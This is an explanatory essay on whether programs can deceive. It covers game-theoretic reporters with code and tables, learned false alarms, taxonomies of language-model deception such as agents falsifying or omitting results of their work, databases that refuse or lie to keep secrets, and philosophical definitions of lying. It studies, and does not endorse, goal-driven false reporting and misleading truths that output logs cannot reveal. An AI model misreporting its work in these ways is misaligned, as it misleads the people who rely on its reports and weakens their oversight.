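# Programs that tell the truth or lie depending on a goal, and what separates them from honest ones

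## A program that reports whatever serves its goal

A reporting program takes in facts and sends signals about them to someone else. A thermostat display does this, and so does a chatbot that summarizes for a user the work it has just done on his computer. Most such programs pass on what they have on record, and when they go wrong the cause is a fault. But a program can also send the true value when that serves a goal, and a false value or nothing at all when that serves the goal better. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a program deceives anybody. The disagreement is partly about what "deceive" means and partly practical, because anyone who relies on a program's reports has to decide what to examine before trusting them: the outputs, the code, or the process that produced the code.

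Game theorists study this situation as the sender–receiver game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, describes the simplest version. A receiver chooses among several acts, and the best act depends on a state of the world that the receiver cannot observe. A sender observes the state and sends a signal before the receiver chooses. When the sender is a program, we can call it a reporter and call the facts it has taken in its record. In David Lewis's own games, both sides want the same thing. *Propositional content in signals*, by Skyrms and Barrett (2019), gives the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where he plans to meet her; she gains nothing if he arrives without an umbrella. A false signal is worth sending only when the two sides' interests differ.

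A program's goal can be just a number that its reports tend to increase. The literature calls this number a payoff or a reward, and neither word implies that the program enjoys anything. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis (2020) treats rewards mechanically, meaning that whatever earns more of them happens more often.

A report can leave its receiver worse informed in several ways. Suppose a program tries to import ten files and records eight successes. If it reports that all ten were imported, it falsifies, because the report contradicts its record. If it sends the eight file names without mentioning the other two, it withholds. If it correctly reports that the import produced no error messages, it sends a misleading truth, which contains no false statement but still gives the receiver a wrong picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008)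 gives a human example of the last kind. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true but suggests that she hasn't seen him, when she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter, and on the traditional definition of lying it is not a lie.

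Recent work on language models uses nearly the same categories under other names. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by such models, lists fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion". *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deceptive behaviour in language models that use software tools, lists falsification, concealment and equivocation. The categories overlap, since a false total also hides the missing items, so *AgentDecept* applies a rule of precedence. If a model claims to have imported ten files and the log supports eight, the claim counts only as falsification, not also as concealment of the two missing files.

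### Four reporters with no goal inside

*Algorithms of Deception!* (Zack Davis, 2019) gives a numerical example of how far a receiver can go wrong on true reports alone. Davis wrote four very short reporter programs in Python and fed their output to a fifth program, Audience. The world in his example is a source of random outcomes numbered 1 to 4. Outcome 1 comes up half the time, outcome 2 a quarter of the time, outcome 3 three times in sixteen, and outcome 4 once in sixteen (a probability of 0.0625). Each reporter takes a long list of outcomes and returns a list of reports. Audience receives only the reports, counts them, and turns the counts into probabilities. When a report names two possible outcomes, Audience gives each of them half a count.

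The plain relay passes on every outcome as it came. The constant reporter returns "4" every time, whatever happened. The selective reporter passes on every 4 but lets through any other outcome only with probability 0.2, and drops the rest. The merging reporter passes on 2s and 3s unchanged and replaces both 1 and 4 with the report "1 or 4". Davis ran each on 100,000 outcomes, and Audience ended up with these probabilities:

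| Outcome | True probability | Plain relay | Constant | Selective | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.062 | 1 | 0.252 | 0.281 |

Only the constant reporter ever states a falsehood. The selective reporter makes outcome 4 look four times as common as it is. Out of every 16 outcomes, it reports the one that is a 4 and, on average, 3 of the other 15, so one report in four is a 4. The merging reporter exaggerates outcome 4 slightly more. Outcomes 1 and 4 together make up 9/16 of the total, and Audience splits that evenly between them, so 4 receives 9/32, or about 0.28.

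Davis then imagines the programs as people. Audience's life's work depends on the frequency of 4s, and when the 4s don't appear, she accuses the reporters of lying. The selective reporter answers that every outcome he reported occurred. The merging reporter answers that he left nothing out. Everything he called a "oneorfour" was a one or a four, he says, and he may define words as he likes. Both are sincere, and Davis adds that a few lines of Python have no intent to deceive either. He asks whether a `for` loop could "intend" anything.

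Whether the selective reporter misleads depends on what rule the receiver thinks it follows. A receiver who knew that it drops four out of five 1s, 2s and 3s could multiply those counts by five and recover almost exactly the true distribution. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives a starker example. A coin is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, and both biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds on a heads bias, so the odds reach 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If his rule is to report all the heads and only the heads, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

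A commenter on *Algorithms of Deception!* objected that merging two categories is only another kind of selective reporting, since either way the receiver gets only part of the evidence. That seems right, but the two differ in how much a receiver who knows the reporting rule can recover. If Audience knows the merging rule, she can work out that 1 and 4 together have probability 0.5625, but she can't work out how to divide that figure between them, however many reports she collects.

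None of the four programs contains a goal. No line of the selective reporter refers to Audience, to what she will do with the numbers, or to anything the reporter might gain. In Davis's story the reporters do stand to gain, because each one, by coincidence, supplies a good that Audience will order in proportion to how common she thinks the 4s are. But the code would run the same way if every inflated 4 cost its author money. Somebody may have had a motive for writing the rule, but the rule only filters the numbers.

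### The switching reporter

A program that follows a goal has a reason to lie only when a false report would serve that goal better than the true one. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) built a small game in which this sometimes happens, in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. A second number, Y, is 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The reporter sees both numbers and reports 0, 1 or 2. The receiver sees only the report and bets on the value of X. The receiver's goal is to bet correctly. The reporter gets a reward when the bet is correct, but when Y is 1 it gets a larger reward if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2 (X + 1 mod 3). The paper leaves the sizes of the rewards open, so suppose, for illustration, that the reporter gets 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the shifted bet when Y is 1.

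Suppose for now that the receiver bets on whatever number the report contains. When Y is 0, sending X earns the reporter 1, and sending either other number earns nothing. When Y is 1, sending X still earns 1, but sending X + 1 earns 2. So the best policy is to report the truth, X, when Y is 0, which happens nine times in ten, and X + 1 when Y is 1. A reporter with this policy is a switching reporter, and its switch rate is the share of rounds in which it sends the false value, here one in ten. It earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 per round, compared with 1 for a reporter that always sends X.

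The receiver's side needs checking too, since nobody would go on betting on reports that are worth nothing. Say the report is r. Either X is r and Y is 0, or X is the number just below r and Y is 1. All values of X are equally likely beforehand, so

$$P(X=r \mid \text{report } r)=\frac{\tfrac13\times 0.9}{\tfrac13\times 0.9+\tfrac13\times 0.1}=0.9$$

Betting on the reported number wins nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for the number below it and one time in three for ignoring the report. A receiver who knows the reporter's full policy therefore still does best to take every report at face value, even though some are false. Each side's policy is the best reply to the other's, so the two form a Nash equilibrium, and neither side gains by changing its policy alone. If the switch rate passes one half, the number below the reported one becomes the better bet, and false reports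 no longer help the reporter. The reporter also depends on Y staying hidden, because a receiver who could see Y would subtract one from the report whenever Y was 1.

A programmer can write the switching reporter in two ways. One is a fixed table with an entry for each of the six combinations of X and Y:

```
TABLE = { (X=0, Y=0): 0,   (X=1, Y=0): 1,   (X=2, Y=0): 2,
          (X=0, Y=1): 1,   (X=1, Y=1): 2,   (X=2, Y=1): 0 }

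report_fixed(X, Y):
    return TABLE[X, Y]
```

The other contains no table. It has the payoffs, a prediction of what the receiver will do, and an instruction to pick the best-paying report:

```
payoff(bet, X, Y):
    if Y == 1 and bet == (X + 1) mod 3:  return 2
    if bet == X:                         return 1
    return 0

predicted_bet(r):
    return r        # the receiver bets on the number in the report

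report_choosing(X, Y):
    return the r in {0, 1, 2} with the highest payoff(predicted_bet(r), X, Y)
```

When X = 2 and Y = 1, the choosing version tries the three possible reports in turn. Report 0 leads to a bet on 0, which is one up from 2 (counting wraps around), and gives a payoff of 2. Report 1 gives a payoff of 0. Report 2 leads to a correct bet and gives a payoff of 1. The program therefore returns 0. The fixed-table version also returns 0, because that is the last entry in its table, without calculating any payoffs. The two versions agree on all six inputs, so you couldn't tell from a log of past rounds which one produced it.

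The choosing version and the fixed table behave differently when something outside the program changes. Suppose the receiver becomes suspicious and always bets on the number just below the reported one. If the one line that predicts the bet is edited to match, the choosing version raises every report by one, sending X + 1 when Y is 0 and X + 2 when Y is 1, and still earns 1.1 per round. The fixed table sends the same reports as before, and its average drops to 0.1. Whoever filled in the table's six entries had matched reports to payoffs before the program ran.

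Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly distinguish conditioned deception, a trained or instinctive response to a cue, from tactical deception, which is done for its effect on someone else's state of mind. Their example of conditioned deception is a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player's bluff is tactical, since a player who expected a different reaction would play differently. To tell which kind the dog's whining is, they suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The fixed-table version of the program fits the conditioned kind. The choosing version is harder to classify, because its output depends on a prediction about the receiver, but that prediction is a single line of code and only loosely counts as a view of someone's mind.

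Either version can be learned by trial and error instead of written by hand. Skyrms and Barrett simulated a sender that learned to send false alarms, modeled on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give predator calls to scare a dominant animal away from food. The learning rule was very simple. A player draws a ball from an urn to choose an act, and if the act is rewarded, it puts the ball back with more of the same kind, which makes that act more likely next time. In the first stage, a sender and a receiver with common interests settled on one signal for "predator" and another for "no predator". In the second stage, the sender gained an extra module that could override the true signal with the predator signal, and that could tell ordinary occasions from safe chances to gain by a false alarm. A correct response on an ordinary occasion added one ball, while a false alarm that made the receiver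 flee added two balls on the sender's side. The module typically learned to send false alarms at the safe chances and rarely at other times. Its success rate at those chances was 0.896 over a million plays, and cutting the reward for a false alarm from two balls to one made little difference. The frequency of the chances mattered more. They made up a quarter of all rounds, and when Skyrms and Barrett made lying much more common than that, the signal eventually lost its meaning.

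### A sensor that is wrong just as often

A faulty sensor can have exactly the same error rate as the switching reporter. Suppose the sensor misreads X one time in ten, at random, recording the next number up, and always reports what it recorded. The reported number is still right with probability 0.9, so the receiver's best bet is still to follow it. Even a complete list of past reports and the true values of X would not distinguish the sensor from the switching reporter unless the list also included Y.

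| Reporter | False reports when Y is 0 | False reports when Y is 1 | Receiver's bets that win | Average payoff on the reporter's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends X | none | none | 100% | 1.00 |
| Faulty sensor | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Switching reporter, either version | none | all | 90% | 1.10 |

The sensor's errors fall evenly across both values of Y and are a loss when measured by the switching reporter's payoffs, whereas the switching reporter errs only where a false report raises its payoff. When the sensor errs, it has recorded the wrong number and sends it, while the switching reporter has recorded the right number and sends a different one. The two are equally accurate, because "accurate" describes reports that match the facts, whatever produced them. As a working definition, a reporter is "honest" if its reports follow its own record and not the payoff from being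 believed. By this definition, the sensor is honest and the switching reporter is not.

Researchers use the same two differences when they label real cases. *AgentDecept* does not count it as deception when a model relies on a corrupted result from a tool and had no reason to notice the corruption. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces unfounded content, partly on the ground that the system gains nothing from what the receiver does in response to a hallucination.

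The pattern of errors doesn't always distinguish deception from malfunction. A loose wire that happened to shift the reading whenever Y was 1 would reproduce all six entries of the fixed table. Its errors would serve the goal as well as the switching reporter's do, but they would not have been chosen by anyone, favoured by a learning process, or computed by any part of the device. Anyone who calls the fixed table deceptive and the loose wire merely broken has to point to something besides the outputs, and people disagree about what that should be.

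There are three main views of what counts as deception. The traditional definition in philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so a program without intentions cannot deceive, whatever it reports. Brian Skyrms and a number of biologists hold that a signal deceives when it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading, whether or not the sender has a mind. Fallis and Lewis agree on the main point, and Davis broadly agrees too. Sahbane and colleagues use definitions that keep the word "intentionally" but define it by behaviour, according to whether the agent would be content with a different policy if the outcome it sought were guaranteed anyway.

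## Databases that refuse or lie to keep a secret

Database researchers have designed such programs since the 1980s and have proved theorems about them. The design they have studied most is controlled query evaluation, in which a database answers a user's questions but must never let the user work out anything on a list of secrets. When the true answer would give a secret away, the database either refuses to answer or "lies", a technical term for returning the opposite of the true answer.

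Ordinary access rights are a poor way to keep a secret. Biskup and Weibert point out in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* that an administrator assigns these rights in advance and can easily overlook a harmful question or series of questions. A clerk who can't open the diagnosis field may still infer the diagnosis from the prescriptions. Controlled query evaluation instead checks each answer when the user asks for it, taking into account everything the database has already told that user.

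In 1983, Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet proposed databases that keep secrets by refusing to answer. In 1995, Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proposed databases that lie instead. Joachim Biskup put both into a common framework in 2000, and from 2001 he and Piero Bonatti compared them under different assumptions about the user. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) covers refusal, lying and a combination of both.

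### How the database decides what to answer

The administrator begins by listing the secrets. Biskup and Weibert, in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, give the example of a job applicant who may have a terminal disease. If he has it, the user must not find out, but if he is healthy, the user may know. They call such an item a potential secret. Other items must be protected whether they are true or false. A recruiter who must not learn an applicant's gender, for instance, must be unable to infer either "male" or "not male". Sometimes even the existence of a record is sensitive. For example, a husband who secretly goes to a football match instead of doing housework must hide from his wife both the result and the fact that he knows it. The administrator writes the list without regard to which items are true. The user may know what is on the list, so an item's presence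 there must not reveal whether it is true.

The database also keeps a log of what the user knows, which starts with the user's background knowledge and grows with each answer. Biskup (2016), in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, calls the component that maintains this log the client simulator. It tracks everything the user could deduce, whereas the choosing version of the switching reporter predicted only the receiver's bet, in a single line of code.

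When a user asks a question, the database looks up the true answer and passes it to a piece of code called the censor. The censor provisionally adds the answer to the log and uses a theorem prover to test whether the enlarged log implies a secret. If it doesn't, the database returns the true answer. If it does, the database refuses to answer or lies, depending on the method.

Biskup illustrates this with the health record of a patient called Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The secret is that she has both a low workload and high costs. The user already knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The database truthfully answers yes to "broken arm?", because a low workload alone is not secret. A true yes to "broken leg?" would then reveal the secret, so the database refuses to answer or falsely says no, even though the question mentions neither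 workload nor costs.

Biskup gives the three basic methods as short algorithms. In words, they come to this:

```
Refusing censor
    if the log already implies the true answer:       give the true answer
    else if "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret:      refuse
    else:                                             give the true answer

Lying censor
    if the true answer would reveal that
       at least one item on the list is true:         give the opposite answer
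    else:                                             give the true answer

Combined censor
    if the true answer would reveal a secret:
        if the opposite answer would reveal one too:  refuse
        else:                                         give the opposite answer
    else:                                             give the true answer
```

"Reveal" means that the log and the new answer together logically imply the item. A method succeeds if, for every secret and every series of questions, there is another possible database that would have given the same answers and in which that secret is false, so the user can never rule out that it is false. Biskup states that all three methods meet this standard for any list of secrets, provided that the user's background knowledge doesn't give the secrets away at the start.

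### A patient with two secret illnesses

Suppose a patient has two illnesses, A and B, and each is on the list. The user has no background knowledge and asks "A or B?", then "A?".

Suppose a database can lie but not refuse, and it checks each secret separately, which is simpler than the lying rule above. The true answer to "A or B?" is yes, and the database gives it because it implies neither A nor B. If the next question is "A?", a true yes reveals A, but a false no implies B because the log already contains "A or B". Biskup and Weibert (2005) call this a "hopeless situation" in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, since no safe answer is left.

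The database can avoid the trap only by lying at the first question, so Biskup's lying censor protects the statement that at least one item on the list is true, as well as each individual item. It falsely answers no to "A or B?" and then to "A?", which keeps its answers consistent. This requires lying about a statement that nobody put on the list. If the list contained fifty illnesses, the database would also have to deny that the patient has any of them, although a true yes would reveal little about which one.

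A database that may only refuse avoids this problem by truthfully answering yes to "A or B?" and refusing "A?". Its drawback is that when the user opens with "A?", it must refuse even if the patient doesn't have A, although a true no would reveal nothing on the list. If it refused only when the patient has A, anyone who knew the rule could read every refusal as a yes. Biskup's algorithm prevents this by testing both possible answers, whichever is true.

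The combined censor avoids both of these costs. It gives the true yes to "A or B?", because it only has to protect A and B separately. At "A?" it finds that both answers would reveal a secret, and it refuses. If the user opens with "A?" instead, a patient who has A gets a false no and a patient who doesn't gets a true no, so the database needn't refuse a healthy patient's question as cover for the others. The full set of answers, with the questions in either order, is:

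| Questions, in order | Patient | Lying only | Refusal only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?", "A?" | has A and B | no (false), no (false) | yes, refused | yes, refused |
| "A or B?", "A?" | has neither | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| "A?", "A or B?" | has A and B | no (false), no (false) | refused, yes | no (false), no (false) |
| "A?", "A or B?" | has neither | no, no | refused, no | no, no |

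The third row shows that the combined method isn't always better. Once the combined censor has denied A, a true yes to "A or B?" would reveal B, so it has to lie again. The refusing censor answers that question truthfully. Which method works better can depend only on the order of the user's questions.

The table also shows how weak the formal guarantee is. Suppose that A and B each affect one person in a hundred, independently. A user who gets a true yes to "A or B?" should raise the probability of A from 1 percent to about 50 percent. The secret still counts as safe, because the database would have given the same answers about a patient with only B. The guarantee only prevents the user from being certain of A, and a patient who worries about an insurer's guesses would want more protection.

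### Which method gives more useful answers

The cases in this literature differ in three ways: whether the list of secrets protects only one answer to a question or both, whether the user knows the list, and whether the database refuses, lies or does both. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares all twelve combinations.

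Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, found that refusal can give more useful answers than lying while keeping the same secrets, when the list protects both answers to a question and the user doesn't know what is on it. Such a list also causes a problem for the lying censor above, even when the user does know what is on it. If both "A" and "not A" are on the list, at least one item is always true, and the user knows that before asking anything. Applied literally, the censor's rule would return a false answer to every question, and a user who knew this could reverse each answer and read out the whole database.

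With potential secrets, where only the "yes" needs protecting, neither refusing nor lying is always better. If A is the only secret, the lying censor gives a true "no" for every patient without A, while the refusing censor refuses the question for every patient. If B is also secret and the user asks "A or B?" about our patient, the refusing censor gives the true answer, while the lying censor gives a false one because it must also protect the wider statement "A or B".

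The number of true answers doesn't show whether the user can rely on them. Every answer from a refusing database is true, and Biskup and Weibert note in their paper on refusal that this matters in a hospital, where doctors and nurses need dependable information to choose the right medication. A lying database also gives many true answers, but a doctor can't tell them from the false ones. The drawback of refusal is that the user notices it at once, knows there may be something to look for, and can start reasoning about why the database refused.

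Biskup and Weibert report that a censor has to be more restrictive when it assumes the user knows the list of secrets. A user who doesn't know which items are secret has a harder time working out what triggered a refusal, so the censor needs fewer extra refusals as cover.

A database that may have gaps can truthfully answer "unknown", but that answer can also leak a secret. *Censors for Boolean Description Logic* (Studer and Werner, 2014) describes a database of simple facts that records a as true and b as false, both of which are secret, and has nothing on c. It can truthfully confirm "if c, then a" and "if b, then c". If the user then asks "c?", yes would reveal that a is true, and no would reveal that b is false. "Unknown" would reveal both, because a database of this kind with nothing on c can confirm those two conditionals only if it records a as true and b as false. Since all three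 answers leak a secret, the censor can only refuse to answer.

In Biskup and Weibert's refusing censor, when only a yes would reveal a secret, the database refuses if the true answer is yes or unknown, and still answers no when that is true. If the question is whether a patient is ill, a user who gets a refusal learns only that the patient isn't on record as healthy. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* proves that a secure refusing censor for such databases needs at least three extra kinds of refusal. *A framework for inference control in incomplete logic databases* (2008) shows that the simple heuristics behind the other methods don't produce a suitable way to combine refusal with lying when the user doesn't know the list of secrets.

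Studer and Werner's own results favour lying. They use a richer logic that can express general statements, such as "at least one of my co-workers has a contagious disease". They want a censor that alters an answer only when the true one would leak a secret, and that lets the database deny all its secrets at once, even to a user who knows the algorithm. They prove that a censor that never lies can't do both while keeping its answers consistent, and they construct a lying censor that can. In their logic, almost nothing follows from the answer "unknown", which makes it easier to choose a safe answer.

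Denying all secrets at once is a stronger requirement than Biskup's, which takes the secrets one at a time. In the table above, only the lying database gives the sick patient and the healthy patient the same answers in both orders. The refusing database protects A and B individually, but its answers reveal that the patient has one or the other. To hide that as well, it would have to refuse "A or B?" for everyone. So part of the disagreement over which method is better is about how much the database has to hide.

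### When the user knows the rule

Much of this work assumes that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm. For refusal, this assumption explains why the database turns away harmless questions. The lying censor answers no to "A or B?" whether the patient has A, B, both or neither. A user who knows this rule learns nothing from the answer, while one who takes it at face value will believe that the patient has neither illness. Biskup describes the informed user's task as inverting the censor, which means working out which databases would have led to the answer received.

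The method still assumes that the user believes what the database says. Its log records each lie as something the user now accepts, and the censor keeps later lies consistent with earlier ones. Biskup and Weibert consider only what follows from the answer at face value when they design a lying censor, but also consider what the user can infer from knowing the rule when they design a refusing one. The security proof then shows that even a user who knows the rule can't establish a secret. The theorems are about what a user can prove, not what a user comes to believe, so they don't settle whether a lie told under a published rule misleads anyone or whether the database that tells it is dishonest.

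### Later designs and an early forecast

The early methods dealt with yes-or-no questions. Biskup and Bonatti (2006), in *Controlled Query Evaluation with Open Queries for a Decidable Relational Submodel*, extended refusal and lying to open questions, such as "which patients have A?". The database breaks an open question into a series of yes-or-no questions, which the censor checks. Some of these test whether the list of names is complete.

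Later research has largely moved to ontologies, which combine stored facts with general rules for deriving more facts. Much of this work protects secrets by leaving things out. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov, 2015) describes censors that filter out answers that could compromise a secret and otherwise reveal as much as possible. There may be several best censors. With Lisa's record, one could reveal the broken arm and hide the broken leg, and another could do the reverse. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) avoids an arbitrary choice by giving only the answers that every best censor would allow. For simple questions, this keeps secrets safe in the sense that a database without them could give the same answers. The same guarantee doesn't hold for questions that join alternatives with "or", but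 a stricter version of the method covers those too.

Bonatti, Cima and colleagues instead base each answer on the questions already asked, and have the database alter an answer only when it can't put that off any longer. In Lisa's case, the database would tell the user about whichever injury they asked about first. They show that no fixed rule that ignores the history of questions can reproduce this behaviour.

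In *CQE under Epistemic Dependencies* (2025), Marconi, Ricci and Rosati look for the largest set of facts that a database can safely reveal. The conference version, *Controlled Query Evaluation under Epistemic Dependencies* (2025), includes experiments in two settings that suggest the approach is practical. A related system, *PIMENTO* (2026), enforces privacy rules about who may send which information to whom and for what purpose. A language model translates the rules into database views, and the system works out which data the rules release for each query and answers from those data alone. The privacy guarantee holds only if the language model translates the rules faithfully.

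None of these recent systems depends on false answers, although Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* (2000) that information systems would have to misinform unauthorised users to protect confidential data. He was partly describing existing practice. Databases with several levels of security clearance already used deliberately wrong answers and cover stories, which are plausible false entries that replace secret ones. The database researchers' results weaken the word "necessarily", since a censor that refuses some queries can keep listed secrets without giving false answers. They don't fully refute him, because a user can infer from a refusal that something may be hidden, and a system may need to hide that too.

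Castelfranchi expected programs to deceive for reasons besides confidentiality. He expected people to use programs that bargain for them, and nobody wants a bidding program to offer the full value of an item it might get for less. This case is less clear than the lying database, because a low bid is a false report only if the seller takes it as a statement of what the item is worth to the buyer. He also thought that personal assistants would mislead their users for their own good, by steering them away from short-sighted choices. He compared this to a doctor who says little about a drug's side effects so as not to discourage the patient. He took it for granted that some people would build fraudulent programs to steal or to harm competitors. He called all of these "purposively deceiving computers", a term that fits only if a program can have the purpose of deceiving someone.

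## The view that only something with intentions can deceive

Many philosophers would say that a program can't deceive anyone, because deceiving takes an intention and only the people behind the program have one. On this view, a program can still mislead people, and somebody can profit from it.

### Why intention seems to matter

Mahon points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one dictionary's definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. A white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. So would Steffi, who tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi caused Paul's false belief without trying to fool him, and most of us want a different word for what a swindler does.

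Intention can also determine whether the same words are a lie. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" is lying if he wants the visitor to believe that she is out, but not if he assumes the visitor will take the phrase as polite code for "she doesn't want to see you now". In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. A transcript, even with the facts written beside it, wouldn't show whether either man lied.

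This gives the view a good answer to the puzzle of the loose wire, the fault that happens to reproduce all six entries of the fixed table. On this view, neither device deceives anyone, but somebody filled in the table to mislead the receiver, and nobody arranged the wire. If a saboteur had bent the wire on purpose, that would be deception too, even though the device and its readings would be the same. It is hard to distinguish these cases by looking only at the device and its outputs.

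### The definitions, condition by condition

The traditional definition of lying is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Mahon's entry divides this definition into four conditions.

- **A statement.** The speaker must use words or other conventional signs, so a fake limp is not a lie, and neither is saying nothing (unless both sides have agreed on what silence means). Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan add that the speaker must intend the hearer to recognise that he is using the words in a standard sense. On their account, merely stating something already takes beliefs and intentions.
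- **Untruthfulness.** The speaker must believe the statement to be false. Whether it really is false doesn't matter.
- **An addressee.** The speaker must address someone he takes to be a person who can understand him. This rules out lying to a dog or a robot.
- **An intention to deceive.** The speaker must intend the addressee to believe the statement. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

Other philosophers add that the speaker must assert the statement, not just state it. Suppose Yin has no girlfriend, wants his friend to think he has one, and says with heavy irony, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend." This meets the four conditions for lying, but Yin hasn't asserted anything. Charles Fried holds that to assert something is to implicitly promise that it is true, so a liar makes and breaks a promise at the same moment.

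Some philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who tells the dean that he didn't cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but the dean only punishes students who confess. The student isn't trying to fool anybody, yet Carson calls this a lie. Dropping the requirement doesn't make it much easier for a program to count as lying, because Carson's liar must still disbelieve what he says, or at least not believe it, and must vouch for its truth.

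Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Under this definition, deceiving, unlike lying, has to succeed, but it doesn't require a statement or an addressee, so you can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though you were going on holiday. Some philosophers add that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver has produced. On their view, Andrew doesn't deceive Ben by operating on his brain to make him believe in vampires, but he does if he convinces Ben with a bogus proof that they exist.

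Philosophers disagree about whether withholding a truth counts as deception. Chisholm and Feehan think that keeping someone from learning a truth deceives them, while others reply that a person who doesn't know something is ignorant, not mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan also think that people can deceive unintentionally, so even some philosophers who have defined deception reject the intention requirement.

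### What the two versions lack

In the earlier round where X is 2 and Y is 1, both versions of the switching reporter send 0. The fixed-table version receives the true value of X, so in a weak sense it has a record of the truth. But its code never compares the report with X, and nothing in it aims at any result. It therefore fails both the belief condition and the intention condition, so it also can't state anything in Chisholm and Feehan's sense.

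The choosing version comes closer, since it has a number to maximise and a prediction about the receiver. It still lacks two things, the first of which is any sign that the report is false. The payoff function has a line that compares the bet with X, but for the shifted bet it returns 2 before reaching that line, so the program selects the false report without checking it against its record.

The choosing version also has no representation of the receiver's belief. A human bluffer wants a particular bet, and he wants the receiver to believe something false as a means of getting it. The choosing version predicts the bet directly from the report, and the payoff would be the same if the receiver bet on 0 because of a dream. So even someone who is happy to call the maximised number a goal would have trouble calling it the goal of making somebody believe something false.

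A program can't promise that its reports are true, but whoever offers them to the receiver can. Carson discusses two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, and who each know that the other does it too. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he isn't vouching for it, so on Carson's definition he isn't lying. The same goes for a low bid from one of the bidding programs that Castelfranchi expected, unless its owner has assured the seller that it always bids its true limit. In that case, the owner is lying.

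The view also implies that only something with beliefs can be deceived. If the receiver is a short program too, nobody has been deceived, even if a person picked every false report by hand.

### The person behind the program

A person can lie through a machine. Mahon's entry mentions someone who types false answers to the questions on a bank's ATM. A programmer does something similar when he fills in the fixed table so that receivers will bet wrongly whenever Y is 1, except that he writes his false answers in advance and a machine delivers them.

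Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, applies this view to social robots, which are built to interact with people. He writes that a robot can be the tool of deception but technically can't deceive, and compares robots to elaborate costumes that a designer wears at a masquerade. He draws on Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor and the author of the actor's actions. The robot may act, but the author is always a human being, whether the producer, the distributor or the owner who puts the robot to use. A modern machine's complexity can make that person hard to identify, but they are still responsible. This holds even if they couldn't have predicted the machine's behaviour, because they chose to build it that way.

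In the article, Sætra openly assumes, without argument, that robots can't own their actions. He also judges whether deception has taken place mainly by its effect on the target, so intention matters less on his view than on the traditional definition. This difference affects who counts as deceiving the receiver of the switching reporter's reports.

With the fixed table the answer is easy, since somebody chose the six entries. Whoever wrote the choosing version may never have worked out which reports it would send. But if he wanted receivers misled whenever that served the goal, he still intended to deceive them, even though he couldn't name a single false belief in advance. An example in Mahon's entry supports this. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. When Evelyn phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit, Alyce can't know which one it is. If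 it is the fake, Alyce does seem to have deceived her.

Suppose the author copied the payoffs from a sales plan and never noticed that they reward false reports. Or suppose nobody wrote the policy and the program learned it by trial and error, like the sender that Skyrms and Barrett trained to give false alarms. The receiver still loses one bet in ten and the owner still gains. But nobody intended a false belief, so on the traditional definition nobody has deceived anyone. Sætra would hold the owner responsible, which seems fair, but this looks like responsibility for carelessness. We can use the tool argument to decide whom to hold liable in these cases, but it identifies a deceiver only when some person wanted the receiver misled.

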